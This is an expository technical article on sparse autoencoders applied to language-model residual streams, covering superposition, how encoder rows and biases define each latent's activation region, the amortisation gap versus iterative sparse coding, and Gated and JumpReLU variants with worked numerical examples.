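# Sparse autoencoders on transformer residual streams and how their encoders divide activation space

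## Residual streams, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. The language model processes text as long vectors of numbers, and people can learn almost nothing by looking at those numbers directly. The SAE represents each vector as a short list of active units from a dictionary of many thousands. People can interpret many of these units. For example, one is active on Chinese text and another on passages about food.

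An SAE's encoder computes how strongly each unit, or latent, is active for a given vector. Its decoder holds one fixed vector per latent and adds up the vectors of the active latents to rebuild the original. Researchers name each latent based on when the encoder activates it. Usually, they run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what those passages have in common (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) automates this step. A language model is given passages that activate the latent and passages that don't, and it writes an explanation. It then has to sort a shuffled set of passages using only that explanation.

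The evidence for a latent's label is a set of inputs, and the encoder alone determines which inputs belong to that set. Strictly speaking, the "Chinese text" latent is a region in the space of possible vectors. Whether the label is right depends on the region's location and shape, so the encoder's geometry bears on almost any claim about what a latent means.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that word or piece of a word. It then passes through a series of blocks, each made of an attention layer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron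 (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both kinds of layer take a linear projection of the stream as their input and add their output back to it. In the notation of Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, lightly adapted, with h(ℓ) for the vector that enters block ℓ:

h(ℓ+½) = h(ℓ) + Attn(h(ℓ))

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ+½) + MLP(h(ℓ+½))

At any depth, the stream is the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative. The activation space of a layer is the set of all vectors the stream could hold there, and the state of one token is a point in that space.

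If we rotated this space, and rotated every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues call this having no privileged basis. It gives us no reason to expect any individual coordinate to represent anything.

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In a 50-layer model with this ratio, the neurons in the first 25 layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons in the last 25. The stream is the only channel between the two halves. If the neurons compute anywhere near as many separate things as their number suggests, the stream has to carry more items than it has dimensions.

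### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

An MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a meaning of their own and makes them seem a better place to start, but that meaning is often a mix of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one such neuron, called polysemantic, in a small language model. It responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

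Instead of interpreting individual coordinates, we can look for directions in activation space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature (a property of the input that the model represents) has its own direction, and a vector that carries several features is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. In the standard example from word embeddings, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis allows a feature to depend on the text in an arbitrarily complicated way, and requires only the last step, from the list of features to the vector, to be linear.

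A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 features if their directions must all be orthogonal. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in very small networks by training them to compress a list of artificial features into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, then recover the list.

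Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Suppose that the features are equally important and equally rare. The best arrangement is then an equilateral triangle: three arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a dot product of −½. To read off a feature, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow, and set negative results to zero. (The function that does this, max(0, z), is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU.)

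If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three dot products are 1, −½ and −½. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the recovery is exact. If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two features at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the arrows cancel and the stored vector is zero, so none of the features can be recovered.

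So the scheme helps only if features seldom occur together. If each of the three features is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then of the inputs that contain any of them, about 95% contain only one and fewer than one in a thousand contain all three. The ReLU matters just as much. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

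Five features in the same plane settle into a pentagon, where neighbouring feature vectors have a positive dot product of about 0.31, which a ReLU lets through. The trained networks add a slightly negative bias before the ReLU so that small positive values fall below zero. An SAE encoder also uses a direction, a bias and a cut-off for each feature.

It is less certain how much of this applies to real language models. The toy networks had artificial features, and the researchers who built them thought it very unclear which results would generalise. Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a model uses superposition, either. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample in which a model with a single on-off neuron has to predict the next token from four equally common and mutually exclusive features. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires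 for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. The crowding of the residual stream is perhaps a better reason to take superposition seriously there, though it is not proof either.

### The equations

If an activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions, the task is to find the directions and, for each vector, the few that are in use. An SAE learns both at once. Write x for the activation vector. Latent number i has an encoder row eᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ, and the whole dictionary shares one centring vector c. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used:

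zᵢ = eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ

aᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

The first line subtracts the centre and scores what remains against the encoder row. The score zᵢ is the latent's pre-activation. The second line turns it into the activation aᵢ, which is zero unless the score is positive, so that the latent is on exactly when x lies on one side of a flat boundary, a hyperplane. The third line adds up the decoder directions of the active latents and puts the centre back, and the result x̂ is the reconstruction. (Newer SAEs often replace the ReLU with a stricter rule for which latents stay on.)

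Subtracting a centre c from the activation does not change what a latent can detect, because eᵢ · (x − c) + bᵢ equals eᵢ · x + (bᵢ − eᵢ · c), so the bias can absorb the centre. McDougall and colleagues fold the centre into the bias after training. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) omits the centre from the start.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small on average, over a great many activation vectors:

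loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, weighted by the constant λ. Without the penalty, a dictionary with two latents per dimension could reconstruct every vector perfectly by using one for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part, but it would be uninformative. With the penalty, the solution with the lowest loss uses few latents per vector, though reconstruction suffers if λ is too high. Suresh and colleagues also hold every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise training could shrink all the activations and lengthen the directions to compensate, which would reduce the penalty without increasing sparsity.

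Neither term in the loss measures meaning, and neither uses labels or the language model's later predictions. The hope that latents will match things people have words for depends on the data. If the model's vectors really are sums of a few meaningful directions, the dictionary that reconstructs them most sparsely may well consist of those directions.

A latent's encoder row and decoder direction are different vectors. McDougall and colleagues initialize them to be equal, then let them diverge during training. Shu and colleagues describe the standard method for naming latents as ranking passages by their dot product with the decoder direction, but a latent's activation depends on its encoder row. Ranking passages by activation will give mostly the same order if the two vectors point in nearly the same direction. Otherwise, a label based on the decoder's ranking describes a different set of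 passages from those that activate the latent.

The encoder also only approximates the best sparse code. Finding the best combination of, say, 50 directions from a trained decoder for each vector is the central problem of compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, and solving it exactly is NP-hard. An SAE's encoder instead uses one matrix multiplication and a cut-off. Mendoza-Smith cites several studies in which a slower step-by-step search, run on the same decoder, gave better reconstructions. A better code would therefore include some latents that the encoder leaves off and omit some that it turns on.

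Bricken and colleagues still preferred the cruder method because a powerful search might find features that the language model itself cannot read, while an encoder built much like an MLP layer should have roughly the same abilities as the model it describes. This argument is sensible, but it rests on plausibility and does not guarantee that the encoder's cut-offs fall where the model's own would.

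### One token, and the sizes involved

The earlier triangle can also serve as a dictionary of three latents in a plane. Its encoder rows equal its decoder directions, each latent has a bias of −0.2, and the centre is at (2, 1). If a token's activation vector is (2.9, 1.1), centring it gives (0.9, 0.1). The first latent's direction is (1, 0), so its pre-activation is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The other two pre-activations are about −0.56 and −0.74, so those latents stay off. The SAE therefore represents the token as latent 1 at 0.7 and reconstructs its activation vector as (2, 1) + 0.7 × (1, 0) = (2.7, 1). The error is (0.2, 0.1). The 0.2 comes from the bias, and the 0.1 is missed because it lies at right angles to the only active latent's direction.

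The steps are the same in SAEs for full-size models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) is a public collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. The residual stream of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has 4,096 dimensions, and the SAE for each layer has 16 times as many latents, about 65,000. For each token, the encoder computes a score for every latent and keeps the 50 largest (100 in a second version), fewer than two in a thousand. The decoder then adds up the corresponding directions, each scaled by its score. The SAE processes each token's vector separately, so its latents can reflect context only if attention layers have already added that information to the vector.

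The Qwen Team give an example of how the short list can be used. A model they had prompted in English began to mix Chinese into its answer. They ranked the latents by their encoder activations on the faulty answer and found latent 6159, which they identify with Chinese text, near the top. When they suppressed its decoder direction in the stream during generation, the Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained. The team chose this case for display, so it is weak evidence of how the average latent behaves.

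The number of latents in a dictionary is its width, and the average number active per token is its L0. The people who train the dictionary choose both. Gemma Scope 2, the suite that McDougall and colleagues trained for Google's Gemma 3 models, covers every layer of five models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Its residual-stream SAEs have widths from about 16,000 to a million and target L0 values from 10 to 150. For most purposes, Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 and an L0 of 30 to 60. No single dictionary is correct for a layer, and each one gives a different list of active latents for the same token.

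### Where the method came from

The idea predates language models. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could rebuild small patches of natural photographs using only a few of its elements for each patch. The elements they found were local, oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. They called the approach sparse coding, and the wider field that grew around the problem is called dictionary learning.

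The use of sparse autoencoders on language models grew rapidly in the autumn of 2023 with two papers, both of which combined a ReLU with an L1 penalty. One was *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. In the other, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer, not its residual stream. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Some latents permanently stopped activating during training, so the team periodically reset their encoder rows to match vectors that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

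It was not yet known whether the method would work on a model of commercial size. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which they trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on the middle-layer residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They found latents that respond to the same thing in several languages and in both text and images.

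These results are now historical, and anyone can download similar dictionaries for open models from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2*, announced in December 2025, or from Qwen-Scope, which followed in 2026. As McDougall and colleagues concede, the field still has no agreed measure of how good a dictionary is.

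## One latent as a linear threshold detector

We saw above that a ReLU latent's bias can absorb the centre c. With w for the encoder row and b_enc for the latent's own bias, the result is the effective bias:

b = b_enc − w · c

The latent is on exactly when

w · x + b > 0

Latent 1 of the triangle dictionary has an effective bias of −0.2 − (1, 0) · (2, 1) = −2.2, so it is on for every vector whose first coordinate exceeds 2.2.

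*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the activation region of such a latent as an open half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, excluding the boundary itself. (If w were zero, there would be no boundary, and the latent would be on for every vector or for none.) *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls the same region the latent's "receptive field", a term from neuroscience. Both papers contrast it with the region of a latent in a TopK SAE, which also depends on the other latents' pre-activations.

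### Orientation, offset and distance

The row w sets the boundary's orientation, and the bias sets its position along w. Moving x along the boundary leaves w · x unchanged, so the boundary is perpendicular to w. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a latent's activation therefore depends only on the position of x along w, and movement in the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to w does not change it.

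To find how far a vector x is from the boundary, start at x and walk straight towards it, against w. Each unit of distance lowers the score by ‖w‖, the length of w. The score reaches zero after a distance of

(w · x + b) / ‖w‖

For a latent with encoder row w and bias b, the signed distance from an input x to the boundary is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, which is positive on the side where the latent is active and negative on the other. An active latent's activation is this distance multiplied by ‖w‖. If we multiply both w and b by ten, the boundary doesn't move, but every activation becomes ten times larger. Training constrains the scale, because the activation must also be the right amount of the decoder direction to add to the reconstruction. But encoder rows in the same dictionary can differ in length, so the latent with the larger activation is not necessarily the one whose boundary is further away.

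The bias also determines whether the length of x matters. If θ is the angle between x and w, then w · x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, and the latent is on when

‖x‖ cos θ > −b / ‖w‖

With b = 0, the latent is on whenever the angle between the vector and w is below 90 degrees, so only the vector's direction matters. With a negative b, a vector pointing along w must be longer than −b/‖w‖ to turn the latent on, and a vector at 60 degrees to w must be more than twice that length. With a positive b, the half-space contains the origin, so the latent is on for all sufficiently short vectors, whatever their direction.

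The effective bias determines whether a latent's firing depends on the length of x. If b_enc = 0 and the centre c is away from the origin, whether the latent fires usually still depends on the length of x, but not on the length of x − c.

### Three latents in the plane

Take an SAE on a two-dimensional activation space with three latents, and fold the centring into the biases:

| Latent | Encoder row w | Effective bias b | On when | Boundary's distance from the origin |
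|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | −1 | x₁ > 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | x₂ > 1 | 1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −3 | x₁ + x₂ > 3 | about 2.12 |

The vector (2.5, 1.2) gives the three latents pre-activations of 2.5 − 1 = 1.5, 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and 2.5 + 1.2 − 3 = 0.7. All are positive, so these are also the activations. The signed distances from the latents' boundaries are 1.5, 0.2 and about 0.49. Latent 3's distance is smaller than its activation because its encoder row has length √2.

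Now keep the direction of this vector and change only its length:

| Vector | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.25, 0.6), half as long | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (2.5, 1.2) | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| (5, 2.4), twice as long | 4 | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Only latent 1 is active when the vector is half as long, but latent 3 is more active than latent 1 when it is twice as long. Someone who names latents by their strongest activations would describe these two vectors differently, although they point in the same direction.

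A latent can respond differently to a vector and its double, but it is not obvious that a language model does. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) trace how later parts of a transformer use a latent's output. This requires including a normalisation step, because the model rescales the stream before each attention layer and before its final prediction. This normalisation gives practically the same result for a vector and its double. Length still affects the model's computation, because each block adds its output to the unscaled stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. A latent's dependence on length may therefore reflect something the model uses, or it may be a by-product of the threshold.

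### Why the encoder row differs from the decoder direction

A feature's own direction is the best encoder row for detecting it only if no other feature's direction overlaps with that direction.

Suppose two features have the unit directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is 0.6, and a dictionary with no biases has these as its decoder directions. If the encoder copies the decoder, latent 1 has the row (1, 0), and one unit of feature 2 on its own gives it an activation of 0.6. With the row (1, −0.75) instead, latent 1 has an activation of 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 for one unit of feature 2 and still 1 for one unit of feature 1. The corresponding row for latent 2 is (0, 1.25). Together, these rows recover the amount of each feature in any mixture. For example, two units of feature 1 and three of feature 2 add up to (3.8, 2.4), which gives activations of 3.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 2 and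 1.25 × 2.4 = 3.

Latent 1's encoder row is perpendicular to the neighbouring feature and makes an angle of about 37 degrees with its own decoder direction (a cosine of 0.8). It is also longer than the decoder direction, so it amplifies noise along the row by a quarter. If the two features overlapped more, with a dot product of 0.9, the row would have to turn by 64 degrees and be 2.3 times as long as the decoder direction. Training on noisy data might well produce an encoder that amplifies noise less but has some false response to the neighbouring feature.

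Trained SAEs show roughly this pattern. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.57 between encoder rows and their decoder directions, with lower values for latents that have a close neighbour in the dictionary. This evidence is correlational and comes from SAEs trained on embeddings rather than a residual stream, but the correlation has the sign the example predicts.

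Liu and Deng examined each latent's encoder row and decoder direction separately. They compared the row with the language model's input embeddings to see which tokens should turn the latent on, and the decoder direction with the output matrix to see which next tokens it promotes. For each test, they counted the latents whose tokens formed a coherent group. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that passed the encoder test was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the network. The share that passed the decoder test rose from near zero to over 50% at the last layer. An early latent can therefore have a clear meaning when judged by its encoder row but not when judged by its decoder direction.

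In Gemma 2 the two tests gave similar results. Liu and Deng attribute this to the close alignment of encoder rows and decoder directions in the Gemma 2 SAEs, and to the model using one matrix for both input and output tokens. Llama-3.1-8B has separate matrices, so some of the difference between its two test results must come from the language model rather than the SAE.

Switching a latent off subtracts its activation times its decoder direction from the stream, which, as Liu and Deng point out, does not test what the encoder row detects. Nor does finding a decoder direction that matches a known feature show that the latent detects that feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that a decoder direction can be geometrically correct while the latent almost never turns on, because its encoder row rarely scores high enough against the other latents.

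### More latents than dimensions

The last example made latent 1's row perpendicular to d₂, which in a plane leaves only the row's scale free. A third feature with direction d₃ = (0.6, −0.8) gets a response of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 from the row (1, −0.75), higher than the row's response to feature 1. To ignore both other features, the row would have to be perpendicular to d₂ and d₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is. A similar limit applies in higher dimensions. A nonzero row in a 4,096-dimensional space can be perpendicular to at most 4,095 independent directions, and in a dictionary with 65,000 latents, each row has far more directions than that to avoid.

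A bias can help keep a latent from responding to other features. If latent 1 again has the row (1, 0), but with a bias of −0.6, one unit of feature 2 or feature 3 produces exactly zero. However, the latent also misses feature 1 whenever its strength is below 0.6 and understates it by 0.6 otherwise. A longer row can correct the output at only one strength. With the row (2.5, 0) and a bias of −1.5, the latent correctly outputs 1 when feature 1 has strength 1, but outputs 3.5 when it has strength 2.

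The bias also fails when the interference is larger than it can cancel. With the row (1, 0) and the bias −0.6, feature 2 at strength 2 activates latent 1 at 0.6. Features 2 and 3 at strength 1 each do the same, because their directions add up to (1.2, 0). No encoder could distinguish this second case from 1.2 units of feature 1, because both give the same vector. The sparsity assumption favours the one-feature explanation, which would be wrong here.

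Moving a latent's boundary outwards along its encoder row prevents some false activations but makes the latent miss more weak instances of its feature. The best position depends on how strong the features usually are and which of them occur together.

### The amortisation gap

Iterative sparse coding avoids some of these compromises because it works out the code for each vector separately, and whether it uses one latent depends on which others it uses. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm, repeatedly picks the decoder direction with the largest dot product with the part of the vector not yet reconstructed, refits the strengths of all the directions picked so far, and subtracts the new reconstruction from the original vector.

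Suppose the feature directions are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and the input is one unit of feature 2. Its dot product is 0.6 with d₁ and 1 with d₂. Matching pursuit picks d₂ first and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing, so latent 1 stays off without needing an encoder row tilted away from d₂. An SAE encoder computes all its scores at once, so it can't subtract feature 2 before scoring latent 1.

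Statisticians call a method amortised if it learns one function from inputs to answers, at some expense, and then applies it cheaply to each new input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use "amortisation gap" for the difference between the best codes an SAE encoder can give and the optimal sparse codes. They prove that under the following conditions the gap cannot be zero:

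- N features combine linearly, without noise, into a vector of M dimensions, where M is smaller than N.
- Any combination of up to K features can occur, where K is at least 2.
- M is large enough, and the feature directions are spread out well enough, for an ideal method to recover every such code.
- The encoder is a single linear map followed by a ReLU.

The core of the proof also works for an encoder with biases. Suppose that an encoder recovers every code exactly. When feature 1 is present at strength 1, latent 1 must equal 1, whether or not feature 2 is present. The bias and feature 1's contribution are the same in both cases, so feature 2 must contribute zero to latent 1. The same holds for every pair of features, so each encoder row is perpendicular to every feature direction except its own. This is possible for all N latents only if the N directions are linearly independent, and a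 space of M dimensions has at most M linearly independent directions.

K must be at least 2 because, in the triangle of three features, the ReLU's readings were exact until two features occurred together.

The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show how large the gap is on ordinary text. As O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge, earlier work had shown that such an encoder can identify the right features with high probability if the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the encoder starts close to the true dictionary. This is consistent with the theorem because the earlier result covers most codes rather than every possible one. Exact recovery is also a strict requirement. Someone labeling latents needs to know which ones are on, but small errors in their strengths may do little harm.

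*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the vector is a linear function of the features, from linear accessibility, where a linear function can also read the features back from the vector. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. With a million features and 100 active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, so a stream of 4,096 dimensions would be large enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery.

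These numbers are rough, because both formulas hold only up to an unknown constant, which the calculation sets to one. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the bound for linear recovery assumes that the number of active features is on the order of the logarithm of the total, which is about 14 for a million features. The bound also does not cover methods with additional nonlinear computation, such as an SAE's ReLU, though the ReLU is a weak example. Recovery also requires fewer dimensions if it does not have to succeed for every combination of active features. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026), the number of dimensions that suffices with high probability for a given set of active features grows in proportion to the size of the set, not its square. A one-pass encoder may therefore do reasonably well on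 typical tokens but fail on unlucky combinations of features.

### Experiments on the gap

O'Neill and colleagues compared the SAE's encoder with other encoding methods on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by matching its latents to the true features and averaging the correlations between their strengths. When they trained encoders directly on the correct codes, an MLP with a wide hidden layer scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder. The gap was slightly wider in a larger test with 1,000 features and 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, the best method started from the SAE's code and optimised it for each input. Most of their runs had no biases, but adding them made no significant difference to the SAE.

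The result changed when each method also had to learn the dictionary. Optimising the codes on the SAE's dictionary scored about the same as using the SAE's encoder. Sparse coding, which had learned its dictionary by iterative inference from the start, did over 10% better than both.

O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 latents on the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. They had GPT-4o explain 500 latents from each and predict from the explanations where the latents would activate. The median score was about 0.6 for the SAE and 0.83 for the version with an MLP encoder, which also had a lower reconstruction error and a lower L0. This is evidence against the worry that a stronger encoder would produce latents that people cannot understand, but it does not settle Bricken and colleagues' objection, which was about features that the language model itself cannot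 read. The iterative method scored no better than the SAE, though O'Neill and colleagues say they had not optimised it for a problem of that size.

In later experiments, Mendoza-Smith kept the trained decoders of dictionaries for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B fixed and replaced only the encoders, using orthogonal matching pursuit instead. The score measured how much of the language model's predictive performance survived when the reconstruction replaced the original vector, with 0 for a vector of zeros and 1 for the original. Orthogonal matching pursuit scored 0.003 to 0.118 higher than the trained encoder, but processed about 13,000 tokens per second on one GPU, compared with 1.8 million for the encoder.

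The range probably reflects the choice of dictionaries more than SAEs in general. The larger gains, from 0.014 upwards, came from a compressed design whose encoder rows copy the decoder directions, so the rows cannot rotate away from neighbouring directions. The smallest came from ordinary dictionaries with 240 or 816 latents in a 2,048-dimensional space, where superposition is not an issue and the theorem does not apply. Neither kind shows how large the gap is in the usual case of a wide dictionary with separate encoder rows.

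Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean better feature detection, either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested detection on synthetic data, where they knew the true features. They held back certain combinations of features during training and later tested each method on them. Given the true dictionary, the iterative algorithm FISTA was about 97% accurate on the new combinations in a simple classification task, at every size they tried up to 10,000 features. But when they ran FISTA on the dictionary that an SAE had learned, it recovered the features hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the decoder directions were substantially wrong.

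They conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary rather than the inference. This agrees with what O'Neill and colleagues found once the methods had to learn their dictionaries. But an SAE learns its decoder from the codes its encoder produces, so a crude encoder may be one reason the directions come out wrong. In a test with 100 features, dictionary learning with FISTA in the loop improved its score from about 0.5 to 0.98 once it had 1,000 training examples, while the SAEs fell short however much data they received. At 5,000 features, the FISTA method also learned poor directions and scored about the same as the SAEs.

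On real activations the differences are small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers for eight text datasets on codes from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% with the iterative method's codes, 94.6% with a TopK SAE's codes and 95.6% with the raw activation vectors. None of the datasets holds out combinations of concepts from training, so the test does not cover the case in which SAEs failed on synthetic data.

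## How the activation function and the training loss set the region

A ReLU latent is on when its pre-activation, or score, zᵢ = wᵢ · x + bᵢ is positive. Other types of SAE keep this linear score but change the rule for which latents are on, the training loss, or both.

| Type | Latent i is on when | Activation region | Source of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | zᵢ > 0 | half-space | L1 penalty on activations |
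| Gated | its gate score and its magnitude are both positive | half-space, in the usual version | L1 penalty on gate scores |
| JumpReLU | zᵢ > θᵢ, with a learned θᵢ for each latent | half-space | L0 penalty |
| TopK | zᵢ > 0 and zᵢ is among the k largest scores for that token | union of convex pieces, often not convex | the limit k |
| BatchTopK, after training | zᵢ > θ, with one θ for the whole dictionary | half-space | a limit per batch during training |

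Of the five types, only TopK gives latents regions that are not half-spaces. The other four can all produce the same half-spaces, but they differ in where training puts the boundary and how large the activation is beyond it.

### Shrinkage under an L1 penalty

Suppose that x contains a single feature at strength s, along the latent's decoder direction, which has length one. If the latent's activation is a, the loss is

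(s − a)² + λa

The loss is lowest at a = s − λ/2 when s is above λ/2, and at a = 0 for a weaker feature. The L1 penalty therefore sets a cut-off at λ/2, but it also takes λ/2 off every activation above the cut-off. This underestimation is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of λ = 1 and s = 1, where the loss is lowest at a = ½ although a = 1 would reconstruct the vector perfectly.

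A ReLU latent follows this rule exactly if its encoder row equals its decoder direction and its bias is −λ/2. In the triangle dictionary, the bias of −0.2 made the reconstruction 0.2 too short. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.4 would favour that bias for a feature that occurs on its own.

To measure shrinkage in trained SAEs, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues calculated how much scaling up the reconstructions would minimise the error. Comparing lengths is not enough, because even an unbiased reconstruction is shorter than the original on average if it misses part of the vector. ReLU SAEs for the MLP neurons of a one-layer model produced reconstructions that were too short, and the problem grew with λ. The result was the same for the larger Pythia-2.8B.

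Scaling up the activations after training only partly solves the problem. The same researchers froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's activation. This removed the shrinkage, but the SAE still reconstructed much worse than their own design at the same L0. The L1 penalty had apparently made the directions worse too, so it may affect the orientation of a latent's boundary as well as its position. This experiment used only the one-layer model.

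### Gated SAEs

An activation shows both whether a latent is on and how strongly. Sparsity depends only on whether it is on, so Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues compute the two separately. For each latent, their Gated SAE has a gate score g and a magnitude m:

gᵢ = wᵢ · (x − c) + b_gate,ᵢ

mᵢ = exp(rᵢ) wᵢ · (x − c) + b_mag,ᵢ

The number rᵢ is a learned scale. If both scores are positive, the activation is mᵢ. Otherwise it is zero. Both scores use the same encoder row, so their boundaries are parallel, and the latent's region is the smaller of the two half-spaces. We can also write the gate condition gᵢ > 0 as a threshold on the magnitude:

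mᵢ > θᵢ, where θᵢ = b_mag,ᵢ − exp(rᵢ) b_gate,ᵢ

If the gate and the magnitude had separate encoder rows, the region would be the intersection of two half-spaces, which is usually a wedge. In experiments, separate rows made reconstruction slightly worse, despite the extra parameters.

The gate is difficult to train because it is a step function. A small change to the row or the gate bias usually leaves every latent on or off as before, so the gradient through the step is zero. The training loss therefore applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of gᵢ and includes an extra term that measures how well these positive parts would reconstruct x if the decoder used them as activations. Without this term, nothing would train the gate to open for features that help reconstruction. The term uses a frozen copy of the decoder so that the shrunken gate scores do not distort the decoder directions.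 Unfreezing the copy reduced performance.

Each training step takes up to 50% more compute for a Gated SAE than for a ReLU SAE of the same size, so the ReLU SAEs in the comparison had 50% more latents. Even so, at many sites in the models tested, a Gated SAE needed only about half as many active latents to preserve the same amount of the language model's performance. Its reconstructions showed practically no shrinkage.

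### JumpReLU and the learned threshold

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) replaced the gate with a positive threshold θᵢ that the SAE learns for each latent. The activation is zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ and zero otherwise.

A JumpReLU latent with bias b and threshold θ has the same region as a ReLU latent with bias b − θ. But at the boundary, the JumpReLU latent's activation jumps from zero to θ, while the ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero.

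JumpReLU helps with the overlapping features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from earlier. The ReLU latent with row (1, 0) and bias −0.6 gave zero for one unit of feature 2, but its activations for feature 1 were 0.6 too low. With zero bias and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6, the latent still gives zero for one unit of feature 2, and it gives exactly 1 and 2 for feature 1 at strengths 1 and 2. Both latents are active on the same half-space, so two units of feature 2 still produce a false activation, which is 1.2 with JumpReLU compared with 0.6 with ReLU.

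*Jumping Ahead* also replaces the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active latent, however strong its activation. For a single feature of strength s, turning the latent on adds λ to the loss and removes an error of s², so the latent should be on when s exceeds √λ, with an activation of exactly s. A cut-off of 0.5 requires λ = 1 under L1 and λ = 0.25 under L0. A feature of strength 1 then gets an activation of 0.5 under L1 and 1 under L0.

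The threshold has the same training problem as the gate. For almost any given token, moving θᵢ slightly has no effect on the loss. But over all tokens, a slightly higher threshold turns the latent off for the few tokens whose scores were just above it, so the average loss does change smoothly:

d(average loss)/dθᵢ = (Iᵢ − λ) × pᵢ(θᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is the average increase in squared error when tokens at the threshold lose the latent, and pᵢ(θᵢ) is the density of scores there. Training raises the threshold if losing the latent increases the error by less than it reduces the penalty, and lowers the threshold if it increases the error by more. For a feature that occurs alone and that the latent captures perfectly, Iᵢ is θᵢ², so the cut-off is again √λ.

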